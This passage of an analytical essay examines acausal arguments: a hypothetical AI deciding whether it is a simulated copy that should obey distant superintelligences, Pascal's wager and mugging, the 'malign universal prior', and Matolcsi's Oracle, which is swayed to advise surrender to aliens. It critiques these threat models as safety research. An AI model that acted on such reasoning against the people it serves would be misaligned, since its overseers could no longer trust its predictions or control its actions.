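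The trillion copies in the critic's scenario support only the claim that TOM is a copy. TOM also needs to know who is running it and what that agent wants. In the table, as the number of simulators rises from one to a hundred, TOM's confidence that it is a copy rises from 90% to 99.9%, while its confidence that EGBERT is running it falls from 90% to 1%. With a trillion copies per simulator, TOM would be practically certain that it was a copy before anyone mentioned EGBERT-2. Adding EGBERT-2 and its trillion copies would hardly change that, but it would reduce TOM's confidence that EGBERT was running it to 50%.

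Knowing the simulator's identity is also different from knowing what it wants. Suppose TOM learns that only one agent anywhere runs copies of it. If TOM is a copy, it must be that agent's, but TOM may still have no idea whether the agent likes paperclips. Now suppose a hundred unknown agents run copies of TOM and all of them reward honesty. TOM can't tell which agent is running it, but it still knows what to do. The agent's identity matters to TOM's decision only as a clue to what the agent will reward. Someone who wants to rescue an acausal argument should therefore look for demands that many distant agents would share, and doesn't need to establish which of those agents exist.

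Adding simulators raises the chance that TOM is a copy only if the number of copies grows faster than the number of originals. The critic asked whether simulators could make enough TOMs to outweigh the unsimulated ones living in the base reality of their own universes. If a region of the multiverse contains ten originals and ninety copies, a TOM in it has a 90% chance of being a copy. Doubling the number of such regions doubles both, so the chance is still 90%. In an infinite multiverse, TOM would need a measure to compare originals with copies. The ratio of a trillion to one comes from counting all of EGBERT's copies but only one original, which is odd if the reason for believing in EGBERT is that all possible worlds exist.

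Late in the exchange, Lorec asked whether the critic found Bostrom's simulation argument unconvincing. Lorec argued that most intelligent people find it at least somewhat convincing, so we should expect superintelligent AIs to as well. The critic didn't dispute this, and replied that the objection was to one particular scenario and didn't rule out the possibility that we live in a simulation.

The appeal to Bostrom is also weak because his argument is about different simulators. In *All of Lorec's Comments + Replies*, Lorec presents the original version as an argument about future humans. Our descendants would have records of our history and might simulate it out of curiosity, and we have at least some idea of what they would be like. EGBERT has no connection with us, so an argument about our descendants doesn't show that EGBERT exists, let alone that it wants paperclips.

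TOM also seems unable to work out from its observations which simulator it has. In a reply to Lorec on a related topic, the LessWrong user Noosphere89 argued that the most general versions of the simulation hypothesis can't predict anything, because every outcome could count as confirmation. If any simulator could have produced whatever TOM sees, TOM's observations don't favour EGBERT over EGBERT-2. A more specific hypothesis could make predictions, for instance that simulations contain visible shortcuts, but it would help TOM distinguish between simulators only if it were true of some and not others.

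Lorec's prediction that distant superintelligences will exploit badly designed AIs could still be right, because an AI might fall for a bad argument. The critic's questions show that TOM would be making a mistake if it obeyed EGBERT for the reasons given, but not that every AI would avoid that mistake. An AI that made it would be reasoning badly about EGBERT's rivals, rather than responding to a real threat that careless design had failed to block. A designer could try to improve its reasoning without stopping it from thinking about distant superintelligences.

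The critic conceded that if simulations of TOM really do outnumber unsimulated TOMs, it is rational for TOM to make decisions on that basis, and there is "no special safeguard against it". The critic's only suggestion was that TOM's makers should try to give it evidence that they, and not EGBERT, made it. The argument about hints makes this difficult, because an exact copy sees whatever evidence the makers show the original, so TOM can't use that evidence to work out which one it is. The makers might do better to argue that there are few copies, perhaps because simulating TOM and its surroundings in full detail would take too many resources for anyone to do it a trillion times.

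If TOM still thinks it is probably a copy, that could change what it does even though it doesn't know what its simulator wants. Suppose TOM cares about the people around it and can give them 20 units of value this year, or invest the resources and give them 100 units in fifty years. If it is the original, it should invest. But if it thinks it has a 90% chance of being in a simulation that will end within a decade, investing is worth only 10 units on average, and it should help them now. TOM has to guess how long simulations last, but it doesn't need to know whether anyone is rewarding paperclips.

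## Do the rival demands cancel out?

EGBERT-2 cancelled EGBERT's offer because the example gave both agents equal weight and equal rewards. Real rivals might not balance exactly. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the eighteenth century, when critics of Pascal's wager pointed out that other gods might reward different beliefs.

### Pascal and the other gods

Blaise Pascal thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, his unfinished notes contain several versions of an argument for betting on God. In the best-known one, believers receive infinite happiness if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. If p is the probability that God exists and f is what a believer gets if he doesn't, the expected value of believing is ∞ × p +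 f × (1 − p). This is infinite for any p above zero, whereas the expected value of not believing is finite.

Denis Diderot raised the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager in 1746, when he replied that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". Pascal's alternative to his own God, "God does not exist", includes every possible world with some other god in it. J. L. Mackie listed the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Odin among those who might turn out to hold the key to salvation. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates, since for each real number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't.

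Cargile's gods are like the 99 agents that each wanted TOM to do something different, and Martin's is like EGBERT-2. A large enough finite reward could still make one of the 99 worth obeying, but Pascal can't make that reply to Cargile. If several gods each offer an infinite reward, believing in any of them has infinite expected value, so the calculation doesn't favour one over another. If one god promises infinite happiness for an act and another threatens infinite misery for it, the act's expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

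George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the god who is most likely to exist, so defenders of the wager only have to show that Pascal's God is slightly more probable than the others. Jeff Jordan dismissed outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". James Franklin argued that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answered that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined further religions. William Lycan and Schlesinger appealed to simplicity, arguing that "absolutely perfect" is a complete description from which God's other attributes follow, while a rival god needs extra details that make him less probable.

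Jordan also offered an "ecumenical" reply, that even if we can't tell which god to choose, we do better to choose one than none. This fails if some god punishes believers, or if there are sources of infinite happiness that don't depend on belief. Paul Bartha modelled the wager as a series of decisions in which each god gains or loses probability according to how worthwhile he looked in the previous round. Some assignments of probability are stable under this process, and Bartha regards only those as worth choosing. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, argues that the usual, ambitious form of the objection fails, but revives it in another form.

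Several of these replies have counterparts in acausal arguments. Tradition doesn't support the hypothesis of a paperclip maximiser, but fame might play a similar role, and simplicity might favour some superintelligences over others. Like Jordan, a proponent could look for an act that many possible agents would reward. But most superintelligences in these arguments offer finite rewards, so a slight advantage in probability isn't enough unless the expected gain outweighs what is lost by complying.

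### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a version of the wager without infinities, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our simulated world to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but the number of people he threatens can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Writing 10^100 instead of 10^10 takes one extra character, or about eight bits, so a simplicity prior might make the larger threat about 256 times less likely, even though it involves 10^90 times as many deaths. In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue on the problem, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

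Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that paying the mugger is just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. With stakes so large, this reply works only if the two probabilities match almost perfectly, because even a tiny difference would determine what you should do. The mugger's statement is also some evidence about what he will do, however weak, and it favours paying. A distant superintelligence can't make a statement, so the reply is more plausible in an acausal argument, but it still requires the probabilities to match.

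The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different solution, which Yudkowsky later called a leverage penalty. If the lives of N people depend on one person's choice, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so your prior probability of being that person should be no more than about 1/N. Multiplying N lives by 1/N leaves about one life at stake, no matter how large a number the mugger names. Yudkowsky worried that the penalty was too severe. If N is 10^80, you would need about 266 bits of evidence to give the mugger even odds, and you might still disbelieve him after he demonstrated his powers in front of you.

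The penalty would count heavily against the claim that your choice alone determines whether a superintelligence fills a billion galaxies with happy people. It has little effect on the example in the first section, where the agent gave each copy a thousand happy years for its own obedience. Each copy affects only its own future, so no copy has unusual leverage. Even where the penalty does apply, it reduces the stakes without showing whether more agents would reward an act or punish it.

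### Ten thousand demands

The demands of distant agents don't necessarily cancel, even if there are many agents with every possible goal. Suppose a separate fair coin toss determines whether each of K agents rewards you with 1 unit of value for making paperclips or punishes you by 1 unit for it. The net demand, which is the number of rewards minus the number of punishments, is zero on average, but its typical size is the square root of K. With 10,000 agents, it will usually be within 100 units of zero, but it has less than a 1% chance of being exactly zero. As the number of agents grows, the net demand typically gets larger, even though it shrinks as a fraction of the total.

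Now suppose the agents lean slightly towards paperclips. Let e be the share of agents that reward paperclips minus the share that punish them, so the expected net demand is K × e. If e is 0.05, then out of 10,000 agents, an expected 5,250 reward paperclips and 4,750 punish them, leaving a net demand of 500 units. Chance will move this by about 100 either way, and the probability that it falls below zero is less than one in a million.

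| Number of agents | Typical net demand if e = 0 | Expected net demand if e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 either way | 5 in favour |
| 10,000 | 100 either way | 500 in favour |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 either way | 50,000 in favour |

With fewer than about 400 agents, chance matters more than a lean of 0.05, and with many more than that, the lean matters much more. So if you know that most agents favour an act, adding agents strengthens the case for it. But if you know the size of the lean and not its direction, 10,000 agents give you a net demand of about 500 units either for paperclips or against them. With a million agents the net demand would be a hundred times larger, and you still wouldn't know what to do. With 10,000 agents and 51% confidence that the lean favoured paperclips, you could expect 0.51 × 500 − 0.49 × 500, or 10 units, from making them.

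These totals assume you could collect from every agent at once, as you might in acausal trade. TOM can't, because it can be a copy belonging to only one simulator, and the weights in its sum can't add up to more than 1. If 10,000 simulators share that weight equally and each offers or threatens 100 units, a lean of 0.05 is worth 5 units to TOM, which is exactly what it loses by making paperclips. With a million simulators, the lean would still be worth 5 units, but the random part would fall from about 1 unit to about 0.1.

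The coin-toss model also assumes that the agents' demands are independent. If the 10,000 agents form 100 equal groups whose members all want the same thing, the typical net demand rises from 100 units to 1,000. Agents that evolved or were built in similar ways might well form such groups. Real demands are therefore even less likely to cancel than under the coin-toss model, although we still can't tell which side is ahead.

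### Would most agents want to have been created?

One proposed reason the rival demands might not cancel out is that almost any agent with goals can achieve more of them if it exists. In an online discussion of Roko's basilisk, a defender of the argument suggested that future AIs with very different goals would therefore all want to exist, and could act as a group to threaten people who didn't help create them.

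Another commenter replied that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Suppose ten AIs are competing to be the first superintelligence and each has a 10% chance. If you raise one AI's chance to 11%, the other nine together lose one percentage point. The one you helped might want to reward you, but the others would have a reason to punish you. If you instead raised the chance that any superintelligence gets built at all, say from 50% to 51%, all ten could benefit. So a shared wish to exist might support speeding up AI research in general, but it wouldn't support helping a particular AI.

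Distant superintelligences are causally independent of us, so nothing we do can bring them into existence. At most, they might want us to build an AI here that shares their goals. An agent that wants paperclips would then ask for a paperclip AI and one that wants staples would ask for a staple AI, so their demands would still conflict.

### Does fame make a demand more likely?

The same defender argued that the original basilisk is more of a Schelling point than its rivals. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station. Likewise, if thousands of people have heard that an AI might punish anyone who doesn't help create it, an AI looking for a threat that people would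 recognise might choose that one.

This works in New York because both people know the city and each knows that the other does. A superintelligence in another universe wouldn't know about LessWrong, or which demands we find memorable, unless it could simulate us accurately. Even then, it would have to want what the famous demand requires. Another agent that simulated us could identify the same demand and reward us for refusing it. Fame might make people more likely to respond to a demand without making it any more likely that the agents who want compliance outnumber those who don't.

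The basilisk is famous because of Roko's post and Yudkowsky's ban. Neither depended on a distant agent, so the basilisk's fame is not evidence about what any such agent wants, whereas an old religious tradition might be evidence about a god.

### Do simpler agents dominate?

Simplicity is a more promising source of bias because it can make the weights very unequal. Suppose you rank the possible agents by description length, and each takes one bit more to describe than the one before. Their weights are then in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first agent has more weight than any finite number of the others combined, so they can't cancel its demand even if they all oppose it. But if the number of agents doubles with each extra bit, the agents at each description length have the same total weight, and no single agent dominates.

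A simplicity prior can also upset the balance between two agents with opposite demands. Suppose EGBERT-2's shortest description is EGBERT's plus three bits that reverse the reward. EGBERT-2 then gets one-eighth of EGBERT's weight, so seven-eighths of EGBERT's demand remains. But in another programming language, EGBERT might need the extra bits. The standard response to this dependence on language, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. That response doesn't help here because we receive no data from EGBERT or EGBERT-2.

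Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Solomonoff's prior, also called the universal prior, might give agents in simple universes a great deal of influence. *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) dates the argument to a 2016 blog post by Christiano. Calling the prior "malign" means that agents with their own aims could manipulate its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next.

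A program could make the prediction by simulating our universe from the beginning and reading off what the person types. Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have simulated ours, and read off a message they have left in some easily specified place. A program's running time does not affect its weight in the prior. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, and the message is easier to locate than the person's keyboard, the second program could be shorter and so get more weight. The other universe's inhabitants could predict the typing correctly for years, then change the prediction when someone was relying on it for an important decision.

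Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, to illustrate how short such a program might be. He guesses that 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life would develop, and a cell to read. For universes of this kind in general, he estimates a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks it would take about a million bytes to specify that someone is using a particular version of the prior to make an important decision. The inhabitants wouldn't need those details written into their program, because they could work out which decisions to target.

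They could also ignore universes where they had little to gain. Xu guesses that only between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that makes the inhabitants' own universe especially simple, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would increase their weight there by the same factors. Xu acknowledges that these numbers are rough.

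He also considers the objection that many civilisations would try to influence each decision and their efforts would cancel. He replies that one simple universe might have most of the weight, and that civilisations with different values would care about different decisions. According to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a civilisation would consider what others were trying to influence when choosing its targets. It could then avoid decisions with many competitors, leaving fewer demands to cancel.

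Xu suggests that even if 100 civilisations with equal weight care about the same decision, each could intervene with a probability of 1%. There would then be about a 37% chance that exactly one intervenes, a 37% chance that none does, and a 26% chance that several do. This may make the attempt worthwhile for them. But it wouldn't help anyone predict what they would demand, since each of the hundred is equally likely to be the one that intervenes.

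The argument remains in dispute. nostalgebraist objected that it depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the universal prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different amounts of computing power. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) took the argument more seriously after noticing that the prior doesn't include the assumption that its user runs on a computer inside the universe, though he still has many reservations.

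Xu accepts that the argument may not matter in practice, because the universal prior is so hard to compute. A reviewer of his post thought this too reassuring, and argued that any powerful AI would be vulnerable if it favoured simple explanations, framed its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and could work out what kinds of civilisation arise in simple universes, a skill the reviewer called "metacosmology". Humans have hardly any of this skill, so we might accept that some simple agent dominates and still have no idea what it wants.

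### The Oracle and the alien war

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. He imagines that humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligence that honestly predicts the results of decisions. Aliens are demanding territory, and we ask the Oracle how likely our president is to approve of our decision in ten years if we fight and if we give in. On ordinary evidence, we would win the war and be glad we had fought. But the Oracle thinks it's probably in a simulation created to influence Oracles like itself. It calculates that the aliens' values are more common than ours among civilisations that would run such simulations. It concludes that the simulators will probably show it a satisfied president if we give in, so it predicts that giving in would turn out better.

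A slight imbalance among the simulators could change the Oracle's answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the Oracle is 99% sure that it's in one of these simulations. Outside them, the president would approve of war with probability 90% and of giving in with probability 20%. Inside them, the simulators show approval if the humans do what the simulators want and disapproval otherwise. If the simulators are evenly divided, the Oracle's overall probability of approval is about 50.4% for war and 49.7% for giving in, so ordinary evidence decides the answer. If 52.5% of them favour the aliens, the figures become 47.9% for war and 52.2% for giving in. The answer changes once about 50.4% of the simulators favour the aliens.

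The Oracle is so easily swayed partly because Matolcsi has it report probabilities and ignore how much is at stake in each case. But it also has to detect which way the simulators' values lean. One critic argued in the comments that it couldn't, because agents with almost any goal would find computing power useful, so the Oracle could infer almost nothing about someone's values from the fact that they run simulations. Matolcsi expected that a superintelligence with enough computing power could learn at least a little about how simulators' values are distributed, and thought that a little would be enough. The calculation supports him that a little would be enough. His claim that a superintelligence could learn that much is a guess, and he said he had low confidence in this part of the story.

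Matolcsi also rejected the claim that "everything and its opposite is equally likely". He argued that all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that would estimate what simulators in general want and then serve those values. This is the acausal version of Jordan's ecumenical reply, and it avoids the problem of choosing one agent, since each simulator could expect to get something. However, some simulators might prefer us to stay in control, for example because they share our values or want to study independent civilisations. The critic pointed out that the simulators might be future humans trying to prevent this kind of capture. We would also give up nearly everything we have by handing over power, so simulators' preferences would have to favour it strongly, or the promised reward would have to be enormous. Matolcsi didn't recommend the handover. He favours deals in which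 we keep a fair share, and he advised readers not to change their lives because of the argument.

### Does ignorance mean even odds?

Critics of acausal arguments still need a reason to set e at zero. One answer is that we know nothing about what distant agents want, so we should treat each demand and its opposite as equally likely. In one of his arguments, Pascal similarly gave God's existence a probability of one half because reason could not settle the question. Ian Hacking called this "a monstrous premiss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having equally strong evidence on both sides from having no evidence at all.

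Even odds are more defensible for opposite demands than for God's existence, because swapping "reward" and "punish" turns one hypothesis into the other. But the square-root calculation relied on a much stronger assumption than even odds. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 50% chance of favouring paperclips, you should be 99.7% sure that the net demand is within 300 units of zero, which puts e between −0.03 and 0.03. That belief about the goals of superintelligences is too precise for someone who claims to know nothing about them.

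You could instead treat every value of e from −1 to 1 as equally likely. Each agent still has a 50% chance of favouring paperclips, and the expected net demand is still zero, but its typical size is about 5,800 units instead of 100. Learning that one agent favoured paperclips would also raise the chance that the next one did to two-thirds, whereas under the earlier beliefs it would stay at 50%. Both sets of beliefs assume that a lean towards paperclips is exactly as likely as an equal lean against them.

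Some philosophers think that a person with so little evidence should hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Daniel Filan and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy discuss a sequence of bits that could be treated either way. Someone could be 50-50 on each bit, independently of the others, or could consider a set of possible distributions. If a third of the bits turn out to be ones, the 50-50 model fits the sequence very badly, but the set may still include a distribution that fits. For distant agents, you might say only that e is between −0.02 and 0.05. With 10,000 agents, the expected net demand then ranges from 200 units against paperclips to 500 in favour.

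The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness in 2016, which helps show when even odds are reasonable. Helping someone across a road slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, which might eventually cause a tyrant to be born or prevent it. You have no more reason to expect one than the other, so you can ignore both. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you have real reasons on each side and don't know how to weigh them. For example, saving lives in a poor country may affect its population and economy in ways that seem partly good and partly bad. Greaves suggests that a range of probabilities may describe this situation better than a single number.

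Whether to raise your left hand at noon looks like a case of simple cluelessness about distant agents, but whether to build paperclips may not be. Many civilisations might build AIs to manufacture things, which is a reason to expect some agents that like manufactured objects. Others might build AIs to protect their environment or conserve materials, and those AIs could object to paperclips. These two reasons aren't exact opposites, so they don't cancel by symmetry. The commenter who defended the basilisk similarly argued that an agent that wants to fill the universe with one kind of object needn't have a counterpart that wants exactly the reverse.

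Anthony DiGiovanni has recently extended this worry to possibilities nobody has thought of. We may be unaware of most of the goals a superintelligence could have, or able to describe them only vaguely. He argues that we aren't entitled to assume that the effects we haven't imagined cancel out, and that someone who cares impartially about all the consequences of her acts often has no good grounds for judging one act better than another.

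If that's right, critics can't dismiss distant agents just by saying that their demands cancel. Suppose that making paperclips involves a direct loss of 5 units. With e between −0.02 and 0.05, the expected result ranges from a loss of 205 units to a gain of 495. On one common rule for ranges of probability, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate in the range, so both making paperclips and refusing are permissible. Raising the direct loss to 50 units wouldn't change that, although with even odds a direct loss of any size would make refusing the better choice.

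Someone who offers an acausal argument has to show that you should make paperclips, not just that you may. She needs evidence about what distant agents want that puts the whole range above the 5 units you would give up. A critic who thinks you should refuse also has more to show. She could defend even odds, or she could argue that you should ignore effects whose direction you can't estimate and decide based on the rest. Under the second approach, the 5 units would be a good enough reason to refuse, but you would be ignoring consequences that might be a hundred times larger.

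## Do distant superintelligences give us reason to think our era is simulated?

Anyone making an acausal argument needs evidence about what distant agents do. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, suggested in a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit that our place in history might provide some. If we are close to the singularity, here meaning the point at which a civilisation builds superintelligence, we live just before what could be the most important event in history, which looks like a strange coincidence. Tallinn explained it by proposing that distant superintelligences simulate people in our position far more often than people at other times.

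### A search through possible histories

*If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?*, a LessWrong post, summarises Tallinn's talk. In his scenario, superintelligences live in parts of the multiverse that cannot exchange signals, and they try to communicate by simulating one another, perhaps to trade. To find out which others might exist, a superintelligence works through the possible histories of the cosmos from the Big Bang onward, looking for those that produce another superintelligence.

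It does this with a depth-first search. It follows one history until a superintelligence appears, goes back to the last point where events could have gone differently, and follows an alternative from there. Once it has tried every alternative at that point, it goes back to an earlier one. It never has to start again from the Big Bang, because the histories share everything that happened before they split.

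Suppose each history lasts 20 periods and splits in two at the start of every period. The superintelligence simulates the first period twice, the second four times and the twentieth 1,048,576 times. Half of the periods it simulates are final ones, and about 97% are among the last five. If every period takes the same amount of computing, running the 1,048,576 histories separately would take ten times as much as simulating their shared periods only once. So an efficient search would mostly produce people who live shortly before a singularity, and our position would be typical.

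A LessWrong commenter objected that Tallinn's argument explains too much. If the number of simulated people grows exponentially up to the singularity and the search is as efficient as possible, we should be a fraction of a second away from it, not years or decades. The strength of this objection depends on how often the histories split. If they split every second, half of the simulated time falls in the last second. If they split every ten years, about one simulated person in eight lives between 20 and 30 years before the singularity, which would make us unremarkable. The argument therefore needs a reason for the slower rate, perhaps that smaller differences rarely change which AI a civilisation builds.

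The same commenter asked why superintelligences would study people like us when they are presumably more interested in each other. A superintelligence that wants to trade with another has to predict what the other will do, so it might use nearly all its computing power to simulate minds that exist after the singularity. Most simulated observers would then live after the singularity, and we would still have to explain why we live before it. Another commenter answered that origins matter for understanding which superintelligences one might encounter. That gives a superintelligence a reason to study us, but not to use more computing power on us than on our successors.

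### How the counting rule changes the result

In his Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two principles for reasoning from the fact that you exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you multiply it by the share of observers in some wider group, called the reference class, who have your evidence.

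A LessWrong writer applied SIA to Tallinn's model and found that SIA did not support it. Most simulated people in a branching search live in the last stage, but we already know how developed our civilisation is and want to know whether any stage comes after ours. The table uses invented numbers to compare four possible worlds, three of which contain a search where the number of histories doubles at each stage.

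| Possible world | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations at all stages | Share at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage search, with our stage last | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| Five-stage search, with our stage fourth | 8 | 31 | 26% |
| Four-stage search, with our stage third | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| Eight separate histories of four stages each | 8 | 32 | 25% |

SIA favours none of three of these worlds over the others, because each has eight civilisations at our stage, and it counts against only the world with four. Someone who uses SIA and still thinks we are in the last stage of a search must have assumed beforehand that such a world was more likely, for instance because it has a smaller total population. SSA favours Tallinn's picture by about two to one if the reference class contains only the civilisations in the table. Carlsmith points out that a wider class can reverse this result. A mature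 civilisation probably has many more citizens than simulated people, so if the class includes those citizens, you should have expected to be one of them. Finding that you aren't is evidence against worlds with many mature civilisations, which Tallinn's argument depends on.

SIA also favours much odder simulators than Tallinn's. It strongly supports the hypothesis that some superintelligence simulates only you, over and over. The LessWrong writer concluded that this hypothesis would be more probable than any other unless its starting probability were extremely low. Shulman and Xu argued in 2021 that SIA favours simulations run by a powerful civilisation that devotes a lot of resources to people at our stage. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for their argument, which is that more outlandish worlds could contain even more people with our evidence. He thinks SIA ultimately makes you certain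 that the universe is infinite, and he knows of no good way to compare the numbers of observers in infinite worlds.

### Mapping future rivals

In 2025 another LessWrong post, *Our Reality*, proposed a more practical motive. An AI that is expanding through its own universe may eventually meet other AIs. To learn what they will want, it simulates many biological civilisations up to the point where they build superintelligence and records what kind each one builds. The results help it decide how much of its resources to put into weapons, and might let it reach agreements with its rivals before they meet. A commenter on Tallinn's talk had suggested a similar defensive motive in 2011.

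The post's argument has four premises. Humanity is likely to build a "paperclip maximiser", meaning an AI that seeks resources for some goal of its own, almost certainly not paperclips. Humans are a fairly typical species, so other civilisations often build such AIs too. These AIs would devote a lot of resources to predicting the superintelligences they might meet. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us.

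Unlike Tallinn's argument, *Our Reality* also gives a reason to simulate us and stop before the singularity. A simulated superintelligence might find a way to harm the AI running the simulation, and other superintelligences might regard simulating one as a hostile act. Simulating the people who build it is safer and takes less computation. There are also far fewer kinds of evolved mind than kinds of possible AI, so an AI could sample evolved minds and see what they produce.

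The post claims that its hypothesis explains a long list of facts, including the absence of aliens, the reckless race to build AI and the existence of suffering. Suffering is some evidence for simulators who don't care and against kind descendants, because many people would refuse to create simulations full of it. Other items show how easily the hypothesis can fit any observation. The post counts the world's complexity as support because an accurate model would be complex, and also counts the simplicity of physical laws because simple laws take little computation. It admits that these two points are in tension.

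Its main prediction is that the simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure nobody ever builds one. Nobody inside would be left to confirm this. It also predicts that someone at OpenAI is less likely to notice a glitch than someone at a malaria charity, because a glitch that influenced AI development would spoil the data. This could be tested only if people had confirmed glitches to compare.

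Commenters doubted that the AI would need to simulate conscious people. Engineers simulate aeroplanes without modelling every molecule, and an AI could simulate far more civilisations if it simplified them. A defender of the hypothesis answered that it could simulate the minds in detail and their surroundings only roughly. In a separate discussion, someone argued that the minds have to be detailed because small events in anyone's life might eventually affect which AI gets built. But if the outcome is that sensitive, no single run will match a real civilisation. The AI could at best estimate how often each kind of superintelligence arises, and rougher models might be good enough for that.

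### Which motives have support?

Tallinn's argument and *Our Reality* both assume that superintelligences want to know about one another. This is the most plausible part of either argument, because the information would be useful for almost any goal. One commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that an AI that shared its makers' values would want this information just as much as a paperclip maximiser would. We can therefore accept this motive without guessing anyone's ultimate goals, but for the same reason we can infer very little from it about who might be simulating us.

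The information is worth the resources needed to get it only if the superintelligence can use it. Tallinn's version requires superintelligences to be willing to trade with partners they can never contact, while the rival-mapping version requires the AI to expect to meet other AIs one day. The rival-mapping version needs no unusual decision theory, but *Our Reality* concedes that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that the AI expects to meet no others.

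It is less clear that simulating whole civilisations is the best way to get the information. *Our Reality* accepts that an AI might estimate what its rivals are like without simulations, or that all superintelligences might turn out to be predictable to each other. Katja Grace, in *Are we so good to simulate*, objects to the common inference that a future civilisation would simulate our history because doing so would take very few of its resources. If so, the same would be true of an astronomical number of other projects, and with finite resources it will carry out only a few of them. One reply was that only a few simulations of us are needed, because there is only one original. That is true, but someone still has to choose our history over the alternatives.

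Another commenter on Grace's post expected abstract reasoning to provide most of what a superintelligence needs for acausal trade, but he still expected many simulations, partly because each method has diminishing returns. He guessed that simulations for science or trade have more than 1/100,000 of all measure and that about half of this is near our position. Unsimulated people in our position might have far less. If they had a billionth of all measure, the simulated ones would outweigh them by 5,000 to one. He said he was very unconfident in his estimate, and nobody has a good way to check it.

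Even if one of these motives is real, it doesn't give the simulator a reason to reward us. An AI that is mapping its rivals wants to know what we would do anyway, and rewarding us afterwards would use up resources without teaching it anything. Tallinn's superintelligences might reward their trading partners, but they are looking to trade with the AI we would build. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had suggested an idea like the one in *Our Reality*, saw no practical consequence either. He thought such a simulation would be most useful if its physics matched the real world's, so he would do much the same whether or not he was in one.

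### Lermen's reply to Alexander

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen criticised Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, for giving a high probability to our being in a simulation related to the current development of AI. The median answer in a 2011 survey of LessWrong users was 5%. According to Lermen, Alexander thinks the only argument against the idea is that it's too weird, and treats his own unusual closeness to the singularity as evidence for it.

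Lermen replied that people who read Alexander's blog and enjoy puzzles about their own existence are the kind of people who start AI companies or work on AI safety. The same curiosity leads to both, so it isn't surprising that those who discuss the puzzle are close to the singularity. This explains why they work in AI but not why they live in this century, which is the coincidence Tallinn was trying to explain. Lermen also doubted that our era is as pivotal as it seems. An engineer who approves a small improvement to an AI company's software may have very little influence on the outcome, which may have been easier to change decades ago.

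Lermen also argued that Bostrom's conclusion holds only if civilisations mostly run simulations of their ancestors. Many other simulations would have visible signs, such as a missing history or a simulator who appears as a god. We see no such signs, which Lermen takes as evidence that we aren't in a simulation. It is evidence, but it may be weak. Suppose that for every unsimulated person there are 10 people in realistic simulations and 1,000 in obviously artificial ones. Before you look around, you should be 99.9% sure that you are in a simulation. Seeing a realistic world rules out the 1,000 and leaves you 91% sure. Bostrom's conclusion can therefore hold if people in realistic simulations greatly outnumber unsimulated people like us, even if most simulations are obviously artificial.

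Grace doubted that a civilisation would run far more deceived people than had ever lived unsimulated, because a mind takes about as much computing whether or not it is deceived. But an example from a commenter on her post suggests that doing so could require only a tiny share of a civilisation's resources. If 10^12 people live before simulations become possible and their descendants create 10^18 virtual minds, deceiving one in 10,000 of those minds would produce a hundred deceived people for every unsimulated one.

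Lermen's doubts about motive are harder to answer. He says he would never arrange thousands of stones into prime-numbered piles, however rich he became, and he suspects that a superintelligence would have as little interest in simulating us. The best reason he had heard came from Nate Soares, who suggested that superintelligences might simulate civilisations to predict each other's preferences, though Soares himself thought this unlikely. A commenter replied that humans would love to simulate the origin of life, although the first living things were far simpler than we are. This makes scientific curiosity a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that curiosity would produce enough simulations to matter.

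Lermen accepts that we might be in a simulation. He mainly objects to some people's suggestion that we should plead or bargain with whoever runs it. Pleading or bargaining would require simulators who listen to us and might change their minds. He suspects that if they cared about our welfare, we wouldn't be here.

### Can the count do without a motive?

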